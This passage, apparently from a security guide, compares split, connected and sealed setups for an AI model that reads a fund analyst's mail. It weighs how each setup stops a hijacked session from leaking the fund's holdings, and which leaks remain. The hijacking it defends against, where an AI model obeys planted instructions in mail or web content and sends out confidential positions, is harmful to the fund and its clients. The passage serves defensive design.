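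With the split setting, the assistant can list the companies that each message mentions, and ordinary software can match the list against the holdings on the fund's own computers. This avoids giving the holdings to a model that has read strangers' mail. But the matching would miss a message about a strike at a glass factory that supplies a brewer the fund has invested in, because the message doesn't name the brewer. The fund would also have to keep brokers' trade confirmations out of the mail the assistant reads, since they come from outside but reveal the fund's trades.

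The connected setting is the most useful for research and the hardest to maintain. Somebody has to label every source correctly, check every new tool, and decide what to do when the software blocks a search the analyst needs.

For the morning question, the sealed setting is probably the best choice, because the answer needs nothing from the web. If a message makes her want to research the brewer, she can open a new session with web access but no mail or holdings. An attacker who hijacks that session cannot steal the fund's positions. Someone watching its traffic may still work out that she is interested in the brewer, and the decoys and VPNs described earlier only partly hide this.
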